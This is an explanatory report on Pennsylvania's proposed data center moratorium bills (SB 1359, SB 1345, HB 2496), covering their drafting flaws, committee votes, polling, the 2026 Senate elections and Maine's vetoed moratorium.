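According to WVIA, Gaughan said in January that if data centers put unique burdens on utilities, emergency services, housing and the environment, it was reasonable for the state to let host counties recover some of the cost. Pennsylvania's 2012 shale gas law offers a model. It let counties with shale wells adopt a yearly fee on each well, set by a state schedule. If a county declined, its municipalities could still impose the fee if enough of them agreed.

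The Public Utility Commission collects the money. After some state agencies take fixed amounts, 60% goes to local governments in the counties with wells and 40% to a statewide fund for environmental and infrastructure projects. Municipalities that host wells and their neighbors both get a share of the local money. A data center fee built this way could pay Scranton for the effects of data centers in Archbald or Ransom Township, while a borough's private agreement with a developer does not have to compensate neighboring communities.

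The gas fee is charged per well, so the legislature would need a different basis for data centers, and megawatts would be a simple one. At an illustrative $5,000 per MW, Wildcat Ridge would have paid $8 million a year at full power. A very high fee would drive projects away, because a data center developer can go to Ohio, while a gas company has to drill where the gas is. A single statewide rate would at least stop Pennsylvania towns from undercutting one another.

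Lackawanna County almost certainly could not impose such a fee on its own, as Gaughan and Welby suspected. Pennsylvania's local governments can tax only what the legislature allows. Lackawanna's home-rule charter gives it more freedom over its own government, but not the power to create a new kind of tax. The MPC also bars municipalities from requiring payments for off-site improvements as a condition of approval, except where it specifically allows them, as for some road costs. A developer can still agree to pay.

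### What three years of study could answer

Much of the work Gaughan wanted would take less than three years. State agencies and the river commissions could add up the proposed campuses' water demand and compare it with the supply in a drought. They would need figures for peak-day water use and cooling plans, which a law could require developers to provide. State economists could model an impact fee or the repeal of the tax exemption in a few months.

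The health argument is harder to test. Researchers could model the exhaust from several campuses within a year, but to check the model they need data on how often generators actually run and on the nearby air quality when they do. They could collect that data in Virginia now. Later they could collect it under Pennsylvania's climate and grid conditions at Amazon's site in Luzerne County, which a moratorium on new approvals would not close. Noise near such sites would take only months to measure.

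Three years would not be enough to find out whether living near a data center raises the risk of cancer or heart disease, which can take decades to develop. But Pennsylvania could use the time to measure air quality, noise and well levels around proposed sites before anyone builds. Without those measurements, it would be hard to prove later that a data center had changed any of them.

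## How the pause was written

SB 1359, Senator Katie Muth's *Statewide Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium Act* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2026), would stop approvals of large data centers for 36 months. The three-page bill does not require the state to take those baseline measurements or to study anything else. Muth introduced it on 4 June 2026 with two cosponsors, including Senator Rosemary Brown, whose district reaches into Lackawanna County. Two other bills, HB 2496 and SB 1345, would let each municipality choose a shorter pause.

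### Which data centers SB 1359 covers

Under the bill, a hyperscale data center is a retail electricity customer's facility that mainly stores, processes or distributes data and whose maximum monthly demand reaches a threshold. The threshold is 20 MW where the local utility's peak load is at least 2,500 MW, and 1 MW everywhere else.

Muth had proposed the same two figures to the Public Utility Commission for its model tariff, where they make more sense because a 1 MW customer can affect the finances of a very small utility. But that customer makes no more noise and uses no more water than a 1 MW customer of a large utility, so the utility's size is a poor guide to which sites need a pause. In some parts of the state, the lower threshold could stop a hospital or college from putting up its own server building.

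In nearly all of Lackawanna County the threshold would be 20 MW, because PPL, which serves the Scranton area, has a peak load of roughly 7,000 MW. Olyphant may be an exception, because the borough runs its own small electric system and the bill does not define "electric distribution company". The choice of threshold would hardly matter for the campuses proposed in the county. Wildcat Ridge, at 1.6 GW, was 80 times the higher threshold. The lower one would matter more in neighboring Luzerne County, where UGI's much smaller electric division serves some towns.

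A developer could not escape the bill by dividing a campus into small buildings, because the bill adds together the demand of buildings at a single location. Four 6 MW buildings on one site would each fall below the 20 MW threshold, but their total is 24 MW, so the pause would cover all four, even if unrelated companies owned them. The bill does not define "single location", however, so developers could dispute whether two campuses on opposite sides of a road count as one.

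Another rule adds the load of affiliates and commonly owned companies to the customer's own. Muth may have meant only affiliates on the same site, but the text has no such limit, and it counts all their load, not just load from data centers. Read literally, it would make a 2 MW data center "hyperscale" if its owner used another 18 MW in offices and warehouses elsewhere.

The definition could also miss some very large projects, because a campus that generates all its own power may not be a retail electric customer. The utility commission's model tariff has a clause to cover such campuses, but SB 1359 does not.

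### What the bill would stop

Section 3(a) pauses the development and permitting of new hyperscale data centers and the expansion of existing ones. It also pauses any expansion that would push a smaller data center over the hyperscale threshold. Data centers already running could stay open.

The same section pauses new power plants and transmission lines "required to power a hyperscale data center." That clearly covers a gas plant that a developer builds on a campus for its own use. Plants and lines on the shared grid are harder to classify because they supply everyone, and the bill has no test for whether a data center requires them. The utility commission's "but for" test might have worked. Without a test, opponents could try to block a power plant that would also have supplied households, in a region already short of capacity.

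Section 3(c) bars state and local governments from accepting an application for the "siting, construction or commencement of operation of a data center," or issuing a permit or approval based on one. The sentence doesn't include the word "hyperscale," so taken literally, it would stop every new data center in Pennsylvania, whatever its size.

The broad wording of section 3(c) is probably a drafting mistake. The bill's title refers only to hyperscale data centers, and the thresholds would have almost no purpose if the section covered all data centers. A court could read it narrowly for those reasons. But section 3(a) carefully distinguishes a data center from a hyperscale one, and judges usually assume that legislators who use different terms mean different things. Adding the word "hyperscale" to section 3(c) would settle the matter.

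The wording of SB 1359 may have come from New York. A Senate bill there would have paused permits for the "siting, construction, or commencement of operation" of data centers, but only those capable of using 20 MW or more, according to DLA Piper's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. SB 1359 also binds any "public benefit corporation of the Commonwealth." New York uses the term "public benefit corporation" for bodies such as its Metropolitan Transportation Authority, while Pennsylvania usually calls them authorities.

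"Commencement of operation" could also cover nearly finished buildings. A developer with a valid building permit might complete a data center and then be unable to get approval to open it. New York's legislators later passed a different bill that exempts projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval*. SB 1359 has no such exemption, though developers who have already started building have the strongest case in court.

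The act would take effect immediately, so developers would have no time to file ahead of it. Any agency or municipal action that violated it would be void. The attorney general could sue to enforce it, but the bill sets no fines. Voiding approvals is probably a strong enough sanction, since few lenders would finance a building whose permit has no legal force. The bill does not expressly let residents sue, though neighbors could presumably cite the act in an ordinary zoning appeal.

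### The bill and Gaughan's letter

Gaughan asked the state to do five things during the pause, and SB 1359 provides for none of them. The bill does not require a study of energy and water or an evaluation of the effects on land and the environment. It does not assign anyone to write siting standards, and it does not address taxes, impact fees or NDAs. The pause would end after 36 months, whether or not the state had done any of this work.

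In other respects the bill goes beyond the letter. Gaughan wanted to pause new approvals of large data centers, but the bill also covers 1 MW sites, which are not large. It would also halt power plants, which he did not ask the state to do, according to WVIA's account of the letter.

Muth's supporters could reply that a moratorium bill doesn't have to contain everything, because state agencies can begin studies without it and the General Assembly can pass standards separately. In *Senate Committee Votes on Brown's Statewide Data Center Moratorium Amendment*, Senator Rosemary Brown described the pause as time to "get this right and put enforceable protections in place". But agencies may be unable to demand developers' private figures without a new law, and legislators could let the three years pass without agreeing on anything.

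Maine's vetoed bill paired a pause with a council to study data centers' effects on ratepayers, the grid and the environment, as Houston Harbaugh noted. A similar council, with power to require data from developers, would have brought SB 1359 much closer to Gaughan's first two requests, and a ban on NDAs would have added a few lines to the bill.

### Two bills for local pauses

Representative Paul Friel's HB 2496 would let a municipality pause data center applications for up to 180 days while it revised its land-use rules. To start the pause, the governing body would only have to pass a resolution at a public meeting. Counties, cities, boroughs and townships could all use the power, according to MeriTalk.

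Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that backs SB 1359, dismissed Friel's bill as a "performative baby-step." In *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill While Communities Call* (2026), the group argued that municipalities with zoning can already get a six-month pause through a curative amendment. It had helped four municipalities do this, three in Luzerne County and one in Chester County.

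That criticism understates what the bill would do. Unlike a curative amendment, HB 2496 would put new applications on hold and would not require the municipality to declare its own law invalid. It would also help places that have no zoning ordinance to cure. *Pa. House passes data center 'pause' along with Shapiro's plan* (Hall, 2026) reports that Friel told the House many rural municipalities have none.

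Senator Jarrett Coleman's SB 1345 would allow a longer local pause, of up to 18 months, but with more conditions. According to Houston Harbaugh, a municipality would have to hold a public hearing, consult the county planning agency, make written findings that the pause was necessary, and pass an ordinance. It would then have to make reasonable progress on specific studies, such as those of water, wastewater, the grid, public safety and the environment. Landowners could apply for a hardship waiver.

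SB 1345 covers "high impact" data centers, those with a critical IT load of at least 25 MW. Critical IT load is the power that the computing equipment needs, excluding cooling and lighting. If cooling and lighting add a quarter to that load, a site at the threshold would draw a total of about 31 MW. The gap between this threshold and SB 1359's 20 MW is therefore wider than 5 MW. SB 1345 would not cover the four 6 MW buildings, whose total demand is only 24 MW even with cooling.

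| | SB 1359 | SB 1345 | HB 2496 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the pause | The state, everywhere | A municipality, by ordinance | A municipality, by resolution |
| Length | 36 months | Up to 18 months | Up to 180 days |
| Data centers covered | 20 MW and over, or 1 MW with a smaller utility | Critical IT load of 25 MW and over | Any size |
| Applications already filed | Paused | Probably not paused | Not paused, after a June amendment |
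| Main conditions | None | Hearing, findings, studies, hardship waiver | A public meeting |

### Applications already filed

SB 1359 bars approvals "regardless of when the application was or is received." Much of the bill's effect in Lackawanna County would come from that clause, because developers had already filed for several of the campuses. Hall reported that Representative Kyle Mullins told the House in June that one borough in the county faced 16 data center applications. The clause could also affect lawsuits. Even if Cornell Realty won its appeal over Wildcat Ridge during the moratorium, Archbald could not issue the approval until the moratorium ended.

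The bill does not suspend the deadlines in the Municipalities Planning Code for acting on an application. A township could not approve a pending application, but if it let the deadline pass without acting, the developer could claim a deemed approval, as one did in Muncy Township. The township would argue that a developer cannot gain by default what the act prohibits. It would probably win, but a sentence in the bill suspending the deadlines would prevent the lawsuit.

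Under Friel's bill, a municipality would treat an application that arrived during the pause as received the day after the pause ended, so the time limits would start then and any new rules would apply. The pause would date back to the public notice of the meeting where officials adopted it, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pa. House passes Friel bill to create 'pause button' on data center*. A developer who saw the item on an agenda could not avoid the pause by rushing to file before the vote.

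With such a power, Upper Merion Township's supervisors could have adopted a pause when they began drafting their ordinance. If they had then finished within 180 days, the proposals filed ten days before the final vote would have come under the new rules.

On 30 June a Senate committee amended HB 2496 so that a pause could apply only to new "land development applications", according to the Pennsylvania Senate Local Government Committee's *Meeting to consider SB 1345 and HB 2496* (2026). The amendment also clarified when a municipality could adopt another pause after one expired. WITF (2026) also reported the limit to new applications.

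In the Municipalities Planning Code (MPC), "land development" refers to dividing or building on land, which a municipality reviews separately from a request for a conditional use. If the amended bill uses the phrase in that sense, a developer might still be able to file for a conditional use during a pause and lock in the old zoning.

Accounts of SB 1345 conflict on whether it covers only new applications or unapproved ones as well. Its sponsors announced in May that it would cover "both unapproved and new" applications, according to PA Environment Daily's *Republican Senate, House Members Introduce Bills To Repeal A.I. Data Center Tax* (2026). Wescoe (2026) used the same phrase a month later in *Pa. Senate bill would let municipalities pause data center development*. But the bill's official title, listed in FastDemocracy's *SB 1345* (2026), refers to the "filing or consideration of new applications."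 In *Senate Committee Advances Bipartisan Legislation Empowering Pennsylvania Municipalities on Data Center Decisions*, the Pennsylvania Senate Local Government Committee, which approved the bill, also described it as covering new applications.

The title and the committee are better evidence than the announcement, because the announcement came a week before the bill was introduced. Brown's office reported that the committee made no changes to the bill. A second Senate committee approved it in July, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Senate Advances Bill Allowing 18-Month Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) mentions no amendment. So SB 1345 probably does not apply to pending applications, and neither local bill would have let Archbald suspend its review of Wildcat Ridge or Project Scott.

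Exempting pending applications from the moratorium rewards the developers who filed first, often before the municipality had suitable rules, while pausing them risks lawsuits from companies that have already spent money on studies and hearings. A bill could reduce that risk by offering a waiver to developers who can show unusual losses. SB 1345 has a hardship waiver but probably does not pause pending applications, while SB 1359 pauses them but has no waiver.

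### How long a pause should last

The 180 days in HB 2496 are enough to draft an ordinance but not to study regional water and power demand. SB 1345's 18 months would allow both if the research began promptly. According to WITF, Coleman said any moratorium must have a specific reason, such as writing ordinances or analyzing power and water supplies.

SB 1345 would make the municipality responsible for the research. A borough of a few thousand people would have to commission assessments of its water, sewers and electricity supply, and its neighbor might have to pay for much the same work. Neither would necessarily assess their combined demand. The required consultation with the county planning agency might help them share the cost, but one state study would be cheaper and more useful.

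The study duty also gives developers grounds to sue. A company could ask a court to end the pause by arguing that a township's findings were thin or that the township had not made "reasonable progress." State Representative Jamie Walsh, who sponsors the House version, was too optimistic in saying the legislation would let communities regulate data centers "without fear of litigation." Still, a township that had made careful findings would be in a better position than Muncy, which had no power to impose a moratorium.

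The argument for 36 months is that legislators would need time to act on a finished study. When Brown proposed replacing SB 1345's text with SB 1359's, Senator Patty Kim objected, "I personally think three years is too long", according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center moratoriums backed in GOP-run Senate* (2026). The objection has some force, since most of the research Gaughan wanted could be finished sooner and SB 1359 does not require any of it. Eighteen months, with one extension if the state had published its study but not yet adopted standards, would fit the work better and give officials a reason to finish on time.

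### One freeze for every site

Brendan O'Donnell, the lawyer who prefers curative amendments, considers SB 1359 the hardest of the three bills to justify because, as he rightly points out, it would stop good sites along with bad ones. In the Houston Harbaugh article, he adds that a town with a suitable old industrial site would lose investment and tax revenue, and that one decision in Harrisburg would replace thousands of local ones.

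Senator Dawn Keefer, who chairs the Senate Local Government Committee, said it "is not constitutional" for the state to usurp local powers. That argument is weak after *Naylor*, since municipalities get their zoning powers from the legislature. A pause could still violate other constitutional limits.

Supporters of the statewide bill doubt that local governments would make enough use of an optional power. Brown voted for both local bills in committee but said that her constituents were "not asking for optional measures or modest updates." In Food & Water Watch's *PA Sen. Muth Introduces Comprehensive Bipartisan Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer for the group, said that a statewide pause would give people "a fighting chance" against the technology companies.

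Events in Lackawanna County lend their position some support. If one borough pauses alone, the developer may just go to the next town. A council that wants the money, like Olyphant's, has little reason to pause, even if its neighbors would share the traffic and exhaust. A statewide rule would apply to boroughs whether or not they wanted to pause.

None of this shows that the old industrial site should have to wait. Supporters could say that nobody can reliably tell a good site from a bad one until the state has studied the industry. That is partly true of regional water and power demand, but less true of noise or distance from homes, which a council can judge now. Three years is also a long time for a town that has been trying to sell an abandoned mill, because a developer who leaves may not come back.

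Much of O'Donnell's objection is to how Muth wrote SB 1359. A statewide pause could exempt projects that reuse industrial land, stay a set distance from homes, and show that they have enough water and power. The state would have to define those conditions before the pause began, which would mean writing some of the siting standards Gaughan asked for.

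## What happened to the moratorium in Harrisburg

SB 1359 went to a Senate committee on 4 June 2026 and was still there when the two-year session ended on 30 November, so legislators never fixed its wording. The two bills for local pauses, SB 1345 and HB 2496, won large majorities whenever legislators voted on them, but neither became law. Democrats won control of the Senate in November after campaigning against data centers. Several of their new members want a moratorium, but the party's leaders have not promised one.

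### From Muth's memo to a bill

According to WVIA, Senator Katie Muth wrote in a 12 February memo that state agencies would have to conduct impact studies during the three-year pause and write clear rules based on health and safety standards, not the industry's own. The bill she later introduced, SB 1359, requires neither, and Muth has not publicly explained why.

The proposal gained Republican support in late February, when Senator Rosemary Brown of Monroe County, whose district includes Archbald, announced that she would cosponsor it. In 2025 she had been a panelist at a largely industry-friendly Senate hearing in her district. She then attended a series of township meetings as developers proposed nearly a dozen data centers there, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Are Talking the Talk on Data Center Regulations*. Brown told WVIA that after a year of research she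 still lacked definitive, consistent and accurate information about the industry. She acknowledged that a moratorium could delay economic opportunities but thought it would be worse to discover too late that the state should have acted.

Brown also announced a "Residents First" package of bills that would not depend on a pause. Before filing a formal application, developers would need an independent study of the project's water use and a letter from each utility confirming that it could serve the finished project. Large data centers could go only in industrial zones. The package covered more of Gaughan's list than SB 1359 did, but Brown had not introduced the bills by 20 August, White (2026) reported in *Data centers are ‘redefining’ midterm races across Pennsylvania*.

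The Republicans who controlled the Senate showed little interest at first. In May, Majority Leader Joe Pittman said he had no plans to move data center legislation because he didn't "think we should be looking at individual bills right now" (PA Environment Daily, 2026). The majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor, so his position was a serious obstacle to all three pauses.

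### The rally and the committee votes

On 23 June, supporters of the three-year moratorium gathered in the Capitol Rotunda. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group backing SB 1359, had arranged buses from western, northeastern and southeastern Pennsylvania, according to WPXI's *Western Pennsylvanians head to Harrisburg to support data center moratorium legislation* (2026). In *PA Senate Committee to Hear Weak Data Center Bill* (2026), the group counted more than 180 residents.

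Muth and Brown attended, as did Representative Jamie Walsh, a Luzerne County Republican. None of the speakers praised Governor Josh Shapiro, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Residents call for Pa. data center moratorium* (2026). Colby Wesner, a pediatrician from Montour County, called Shapiro's GRID requirements a "PR stunt to attempt to show concern."

The House voted 201-1 the next day for Representative Paul Friel's HB 2496, according to LevittownNow's *Data Center Moratorium, Framework Bills Voted Out Of PA House* (2026). Legislators of both parties could easily support the bill because it would not stop any project unless a municipality chose to use it.

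The Senate Local Government Committee met on 30 June to consider HB 2496 and SB 1345, Senator Jarrett Coleman's bill for local pauses of up to 18 months. SB 1359 was in the same committee but not on the agenda. Senator Rosemary Brown tried to get a vote on it anyway by offering its text as an amendment to SB 1345. The amendment failed 2-9, according to her office. Patty Kim, a Democrat, and Dawn Keefer, the Republican chair, spoke against a three-year state pause.

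The committee then approved SB 1345 by 10-1 and HB 2496 unanimously, the Altoona Mirror reported. Brown voted for both. Members of Food & Water Watch had asked senators for Muth's bill before the meeting, so the committee knew that the moratorium's supporters did not consider the local bills a substitute.

Coleman told the committee that communities needed "some breathing room" and added, "Frankly, so does the Commonwealth." His reasoning also supports a statewide pause, although his bill would let each municipality decide whether to pause.

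### How the session ended

SB 1345 advanced again on Saturday 11 July, when the Senate Rules and Executive Nominations Committee approved it 13-4, Broadband Breakfast reported. It still needed to pass the full Senate and then the House. HB 2496 also needed a vote of the full Senate, and the House would have had to approve it again because senators had amended it. There is no report that the full Senate voted on either bill.

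The state budget deal offered another chance that month. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), legislative leaders could not agree on local moratoriums but might return to the issue in the fall. Matt Bradford, the House Democratic leader, said that Pittman had "no interest in moving data center regulation legislation." Pittman accused Bradford of misrepresenting him and said Senate Republicans were open to letting local governments decide on moratoriums (Huangpu, 2026, *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched*). His position was softer than in May. But two Senate committees had already approved bills for local pauses, and the Republicans who ran the chamber could have brought either one to a final vote.

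The budget did add a rule requiring data centers above 10 MW to report their energy and water use to the state each year. Companies that fail to comply face fines of $10,000 a day. Representative Kyle Mullins, whose district includes Archbald, had proposed similar reports in a separate bill. The rule should help with the energy and water study Gaughan requested, because it gives the state figures that companies have kept private. But the reports cover past use, so they will not show how much water or power a proposed campus would need.

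Gaughan's request for a ban on nondisclosure agreements also made some progress. Around the start of October, a Senate committee approved a bill by Montgomery County Republican Tracy Pennycuick to prohibit them between data center developers and state or local governments, according to NorthcentralPA's *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026). The bill needed to pass both chambers in the few weeks left in the session, and there is no report that it did.

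Bills unrelated to data centers also stalled. *As Pennsylvania's Legislature Wraps Up Its Session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) found that by late October the General Assembly was on course to pass fewer individual bills than in any two-year session since at least 1973-74. Members of both parties blamed tension between the Republican Senate and the Democratic House. With control of both chambers at stake in November, neither party wanted to give the other a win. That helps explain how a bill could pass the House 201-1 and still fail.

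The three pauses had reached these points when the session ended:

| Bill | Last reported action | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1359: statewide, 36 months | Referred to Senate Local Government Committee, 4 June | None on the bill; 2-9 on Brown's amendment |
| SB 1345: local, up to 18 months | Approved by Senate Rules Committee, 11 July | 10-1 and 13-4 in committee |
| HB 2496: local, up to 180 days | Amended and approved by Senate Local Government Committee, 30 June | 201-1 in the House; unanimous in committee |

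Pennsylvania bills do not carry over from one session to the next. In 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce all three under new numbers, and both chambers will have to start over, including the House on Friel's bill. When they reintroduce the bills, the sponsors could correct the drafting problems in SB 1359 and add the studies that Muth's memo promised. They could also leave out the Senate amendment that limited HB 2496 to new land development applications.

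### The arguments for a freeze

Muth's main concerns, according to the Philadelphia magazine Grid, were data centers' effects on health, the environment and electricity costs. When she filed the bill, she said in a statement published by Food & Water Watch that Pennsylvania was "not a blank check for Big Tech." She objected that technology companies were using the state's water and power and raising families' costs while telling communities to accept it.

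Senator Rosemary Brown put more weight on the risk of permanent mistakes. "Once these projects move forward, there is not a second chance," she said in *Brown Continues Push for Data Center Moratorium, Says Governor’s Proposal Falls Short*. She said that people were not against progress and that she wanted binding rules before more projects went ahead. The GRID requirements did not satisfy her because they were voluntary, and she said Shapiro was "trying to have it both ways."

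Food & Water Watch, which says it was the first organization to call for a nationwide data center moratorium, in October 2025, endorsed SB 1359 as one of the strongest state bills. The moratorium therefore had support from people who wanted better-regulated data centers and from people who would prefer none. The two groups would probably disagree about what should happen when the three years ended.

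Stacy Garrity, the state treasurer and Republican candidate for governor, also called for a pause. White reported that it would have applied to all data centers and lasted less than three years, but did not give an exact length. Garrity did not provide a bill or say what the state should do during the pause. She and Shapiro had both been enthusiastic about data centers earlier, and each attacked the other's past support during the campaign.

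### The arguments against

The building trades unions had a direct interest in keeping projects moving because their members build the data centers. Rob Bair, president of the Pennsylvania State Building and Construction Trades Council, told Huangpu that with measures such as a moratorium, you could "make yourself feel good" in the short term but do economic harm for years.

Bair supported some regulation, including Shapiro's plan to give tax breaks only to data centers that meet environmental and transparency standards. He also supported Representative Rob Matzie's HB 1834, which would make data centers pay for the local electrical infrastructure they need and charge them a fee for ending their utility contracts early. Those rules would help with power bills, but they would not show whether Archbald's water supply could support six campuses.

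The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposed even some of the milder bills. It objected that HB 1834 singled out data centers and was so prescriptive that it would discourage developers from building in Pennsylvania, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also called reporting rules unfair because other large water users did not have to follow them, WHYY reported. A moratorium on data centers alone would be open to the same objection. Mullins conceded that his reporting bill singled out one industry but said data centers could become unprecedented users of power and water. That is a good reason to require reports, but it supports a moratorium only if regulators cannot manage the demand while construction continues.

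Shapiro's August executive order stopped short of a moratorium, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still called it "the old business-bashing Dem playbook," according to Axios' *The stakes of Josh Shapiro's data center pivot* (2026).

Shapiro argued against delay on the grounds that the United States had to beat China in AI. That argument is stronger against a national moratorium than against one in Pennsylvania alone, because a company that could not build in Archbald might build in Ohio or Virginia, and the country would have much the same computing power. Pennsylvania would lose the construction jobs and tax revenue, and the company would lose time finding another site. The country would lose more if Pennsylvania's energy supply made the state hard to replace, as Shapiro believed, or if many states paused at once, as Food & Water Watch would like.

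By August, Shapiro no longer emphasized speed. He said that it was important to slow projects down and that comments from residents had "really shaped my perspective on this matter," White reported.

### How much Gaughan influenced the debate

There is little evidence that Gaughan's letter affected the legislation. Muth had written her memo before he sent the letter. Brown announced her support about a week after the letter, but attributed her decision to her own research and what she had heard at public meetings. There is no report that Muth, Brown or Shapiro credited Gaughan.

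The situation Gaughan described in Lackawanna County had a more visible effect. Brown cited the campuses proposed in Archbald when she offered her amendment. Mullins cosponsored Friel's bill, according to FastDemocracy (2026), and told the House about the number of applications in his area. Shapiro said he was persuaded to sign his order partly by a visit to Staback Park in Archbald, where a developer wanted to build beside the left-field line of a Little League field. Gaughan was one of many people drawing attention to those projects, and the residents who organized against them and Archbald's borough council probably did at least as much as he did.

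### What the polls asked

Polls show strong opposition to having a data center nearby, but that is not the same as support for a statewide moratorium. In an Emerson College Polling survey of 2,000 adults, slightly more Pennsylvanians supported building data centers in the state than opposed it, but more were opposed when asked about data centers in or near their own communities. Axios' *Poll: Pennsylvanians believe AI will hurt the economy* (December 2025) reported the results of the survey, which was conducted by text message and online.

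Quinnipiac University (2026) asked registered voters in February whether they would support or oppose building an AI data center in their community. When it asked again in telephone interviews in July, nearly three-quarters were opposed (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

| Poll | Sample | Place | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson, late 2025 | 2,000 adults | In Pennsylvania | 35% | 38% |
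| Emerson, late 2025 | 2,000 adults | In or near their community | 42% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 February 2026 | 836 registered voters | In their community | 68% | 20% |
| Quinnipiac, 9–13 July 2026 | 895 registered voters | In their community | 74% | 16% |

The margins of error were 4.7 percentage points in February and 4.3 in July. The six-point rise in opposition is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce between samples of that size, so it is only modest evidence that opinion hardened. The Emerson and Quinnipiac figures are not directly comparable because the pollsters surveyed different groups in different ways, and Quinnipiac asked specifically about an "AI" data center.

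In Quinnipiac's February poll, Democrats opposed a local data center by 81% to 12% and Republicans by 53% to 28%, so few legislators in either party would have wanted to explain a vote against giving towns more time.

None of these results measures support for a three-year statewide pause. Someone who does not want a data center in their own town may still welcome one on an abandoned industrial site elsewhere. Another person might want strict rules on noise and water but no pause. In the Emerson poll, 71% were concerned about data centers' electricity use but 61% believed the centers would create jobs, which suggests that many people had mixed views.

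Food & Water Watch nevertheless published the July result under the headline *New Polling Finds Majority of Pennsylvanians Oppose Data Centers* (2026). After the June committee votes, its organizer Ginny Marcille-Kerslake had said that Pennsylvanians wanted a three-year statewide moratorium. They may want one, but pollsters would have to ask them to find out. A useful question would include the length of the pause and the fact that it would apply even in towns that want a data center.

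### The November election

White found that data centers featured in campaign materials in at least 20 potentially competitive legislative races. Candidates of both parties accused their opponents of being too close to developers, sometimes on weak evidence.

The clearest test was the 40th Senate District, where Brown was running for reelection. Her Democratic opponent, Brian Wrightson, owned a technology infrastructure company and had once directed emergency services for the Red Cross. He campaigned mainly against data centers. He doubted that demand justified so many projects, and he said small towns were not prepared for the growth the projects would bring.

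Wrightson pointed out that Brown's campaign had accepted $5,000 from the data center developer James Marzolino. Brown's campaign replied that Wrightson had received money from groups that generally supported data centers, including trade unions.

*Wrightson upsets Brown to win state Senate seat* (Krawczeniuk, Lare and Singleton, 2026) called Wrightson's win an upset. The day after he won, he told reporters that data centers had been the biggest issue in northeastern Pennsylvania. "My preference would be that I never saw a data center in Pennsylvania," he said, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center disgust played big role in state Senate flip* (2026).

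Both candidates in the 40th District supported a moratorium, so the result is not evidence that voters chose one over the alternative. Brown had cosponsored SB 1359 and forced the only reported vote on its text, and she lost to a candidate who wanted to go further. With her defeat, the moratorium also lost its most prominent Republican supporter in the Senate.

Shapiro easily beat Garrity, who had called for a statewide pause on data centers, in the race for governor. In Quinnipiac's July poll, only 24% of voters approved of Shapiro's handling of data centers, while 34% disapproved and 42% had no opinion. But 56% approved of him overall, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Either most voters cared more about other issues, or his August order had reassured some of them.

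Democrats took control of the Senate for the first time in more than 30 years, turning a 27-23 Republican majority into a 26-24 majority of their own. They also expanded their majority in the House. Two other Democrats who unseated Republican senators, Mark Pinsley and Eileen Hartnett Albillar, said worries about data centers were among the top issues in their districts.

It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. The winners' own explanations are weak evidence, and Democrats did well across the state. In August, Lehigh University pollster Chris Borick told White that data centers might not be a top concern for people who did not live near a project. He expected the issue to matter most in close races, and it could have decided some Senate seats without much effect on the race for governor.

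### What the new majority has promised

The day after the election, Shapiro said that Democratic leaders would act quickly on the minimum wage, mass transit, housing, reproductive rights and lawsuits by victims of child sexual abuse. Data centers were not on the list. Jay Costa, who is expected to become the Senate's president pro tempore, complained that Republicans had ignored more than 200 bills from the House. Friel's bill was one of the House bills that never became law, but Costa did not specifically promise to pass it.

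The new members want to study environmental impacts, protect electricity customers, repeal the industry's tax exemption and push for moratoriums, according to Rizzo (2026) in *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* They differ on the kind of moratorium. Hartnett Albillar talked about giving communities time to revisit their ordinances, which a local pause would do. Wrightson wants a complete halt in northeastern Pennsylvania and would support either a three-year statewide moratorium or a 180-day local pause. He thinks 180 days is too short but would accept it to "get the conversation started."

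Wrightson also wants a pause to cover projects already underway, which would invite the strongest legal challenges. He and David Masur, executive director of the advocacy group PennEnvironment, want to change the Municipalities Planning Code so that municipalities no longer have to allow every type of development. This change could help towns after a pause ended, though courts might still limit it on constitutional grounds.

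A local pause has a better chance of passing in 2027 than a statewide moratorium. Nearly every House member voted for a local pause in June, and the Republican leader who controlled the Senate calendar will no longer control it. A statewide moratorium would be much harder to pass. It needs 26 Senate votes, and there are exactly 26 Democrats, so a single Democrat who agreed with Kim that three years was too long could defeat it unless a Republican voted for it.

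The bill would then go to Shapiro, who declined in August to impose a moratorium. Before the election, Seal (2026) reported in *With a Trifecta, Pennsylvania Democrats Would Pass Energy Reforms* that the governor might be "the limiting factor" under a Democratic legislature. Shapiro has not publicly threatened to veto a statewide pause. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 34 senators and 136 representatives, so supporters would need Republican votes in both.

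## What happened to statewide pauses in Maine, Vermont and New York

Maine's legislature passed a data center moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project. A month later, Vermont Governor Phil Scott vetoed a bill that would have regulated data centers without pausing them. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the country's first statewide pause, while a stricter bill from the legislature had not yet reached her.

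### Maine and the mill in Jay

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped the state and its municipalities from permitting data centers of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027, about 18 months after the bill reached the governor. It would also have created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go. The council's report would have been due by 1 February 2027, according to the veto message from the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026). Legislators would then have had nine months to act on it before the pause ended.

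Maine's House passed the bill 79-62 and its Senate 21-13, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). No state legislature had approved a data center moratorium before.

Mills vetoed LD 307 on 24 April, although she wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" given what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states. She objected that the bill would block a $550 million data center at the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay, which had closed in 2023. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Mills expected the project to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the project. Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reported that legislators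 had tried to add an exemption process for projects in Jay and Sanford.

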